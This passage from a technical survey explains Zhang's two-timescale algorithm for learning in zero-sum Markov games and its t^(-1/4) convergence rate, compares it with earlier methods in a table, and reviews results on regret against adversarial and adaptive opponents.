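Zhang kept the hitting-time assumption and raised the convergence rate for the policies in use to t^(−1/4). In the entropy method, a single value estimate both averages out noise and defines the local game. This estimate must change slowly to avoid unsettling the policies, which delays the learning of the values. Zhang's algorithm instead keeps two numbers for each state. A fast average z follows recent results, and a slow value w defines the local game. Both are on a scale where values lie between 0 and 1.

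1. The players divide time into covers. A cover ends once every state has supplied at least one new observation, and the slow values w and the regularisation τ stay fixed until then. Even a rarely visited state therefore gets at least one policy update before its table changes.
2. In each round, a player combines its payoff with the value w of the next state to get a noisy sample of the local game's payoff. It uses the sample to update its policy at the current state with the log-barrier, which keeps each change in proportion to the action's probability.
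3. The same sample moves the fast average z at that state.
4. At the end of a cover, each w moves towards its z. The algorithm treats any difference larger than τ as if it were exactly τ. If z exceeds w by 0.3 and τ is 0.05, the update uses 0.05.
5. The players then lower τ by a small fraction. If the largest difference between z and w is six times τ, that fraction is a sixth of its normal size, which gives the values time to catch up.

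The proof relies on the duality gap being at most 2/(1 − γ)² times the sum of the largest gap in any local game and the largest difference between a state's w and the value of its local game. For γ = 0.8, the multiplier is 50. The policy updates reduce the gaps in the local games. The clipped updates reduce the differences between the w's and the local games' values, because moving every w by at most some small amount shifts those values by at most γ times that amount. When a w is far from its local game's value, each step therefore reduces the difference by at least 1 − γ times the step's size, or a fifth of the step when γ = 0.8.

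For small τ, the step sizes are of order τ² for the fast averages, τ³ for the policies and τ⁴ for the slow values. Random error in an average is about the square root of its step size, so the averages are accurate to about τ. These step sizes let the averages track the policies and the policies track the slow values. Each cover reduces τ by a fraction of about τ⁴, so reaching a given τ takes on the order of τ^(−4) covers. Each cover lasts about L rounds, up to a logarithmic factor, and the gap is proportional to τ, so the gap after t rounds is of order t^(−1/4).

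Matrix games are Markov games with one state, so the earlier lower bound shows that this exponent cannot improve in general. The players do not need to know L, the final round, or the chance of failure, but they rely on computing identical value estimates from their common payoffs.

| Method | Where the guarantee holds | Rate | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic gradient with a critic | End of a run | t^(−1/8) | 10¹⁶ |
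| Best-response learning | End of a run, in expectation | t^(−1/8) | 10¹⁶ |
| Entropy method | Every round | Just below t^(−1/9) | Over 10¹⁸ |
| Entropy method with exploration | Visited states, on average | t^(−1/10) | 10²⁰ |
| Zhang's algorithm | Every round | t^(−1/4) | 10⁸ |

The last column shows only the dependence on t, and the omitted factors are large. Zhang's bound is proportional to the total number of actions, to L^(1/4) and to (1 − γ)^(−9/4). With two actions per player and L = 10, guaranteeing a gap of 1% of the range of possible values takes about 10¹⁵ rounds for γ = 0.8 and 3 × 10²¹ for γ = 0.99, even without the constants and logarithms.

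### Opponents who never settle down

Rationality requires a good response only to an opponent whose policy converges. In a matrix game, simple rules meet the stronger requirement of no regret against any opponent. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) proves that this requirement can be too strong in a Markov game, even one with a single state and two actions per player.

In that game, an episode lasts a fixed number of rounds, say 31, and only the last round is scored. Player 1 scores 1 if the two actions match in that round and 0 otherwise. Before each episode, player 2 chooses all 31 actions by tossing a fair coin, so player 1 wins half the time on average, whatever it does. But over 1,000 episodes, the sequence of player 2's first 30 actions is almost certain to be different every time. A policy chosen in hindsight could use that sequence to recognise each episode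 and match the final action, scoring 1,000 compared with player 1's 500 or so. Even if player 2 reveals its policy after every episode, regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes until that number is of the order of 2³¹, about two billion.

More computing power would not help player 1, because the final coin toss is unpredictable. The difficulty comes from comparing player 1 with policies that can depend on everything that has happened in the episode. The same paper shows that average regret can vanish if either the set of comparison policies or the set of policies the opponent chooses from is small enough.

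Learning in games with states can also be computationally hard. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) proves computational lower bounds for no-regret learning, both for general algorithms and for those restricted to Markovian policies, which ignore how the players reached the current state. These bounds concern games where the players' interests need not be opposed, so they do not rule out efficient self-play in zero-sum games.

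Low policy regret is a still stronger demand. Policy regret compares a player's payoff with what another policy would have earned once the opponent had reacted to it. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) finds that achieving low policy regret is also statistically hard in general. It gives guarantees against opponents who have limited memory and react in a consistent way, but these guarantees get worse when some states are hard to reach. The paper leaves open whether that is unavoidable, and some steps of its algorithms are computationally inefficient.

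A weaker requirement is that a player earn at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. In the 31-round game, the value is 1/2 per episode, which is what player 1 gets. Nash-V meets this requirement, and the path-convergent algorithm of Cai and colleagues (2023) builds on Nash-V and so has the same guarantee. In a Markov game, a player can therefore use an algorithm that guarantees the value as a safe fallback in place of the no-regret algorithm, though it may miss much of what the player could gain against a weak but changing opponent.
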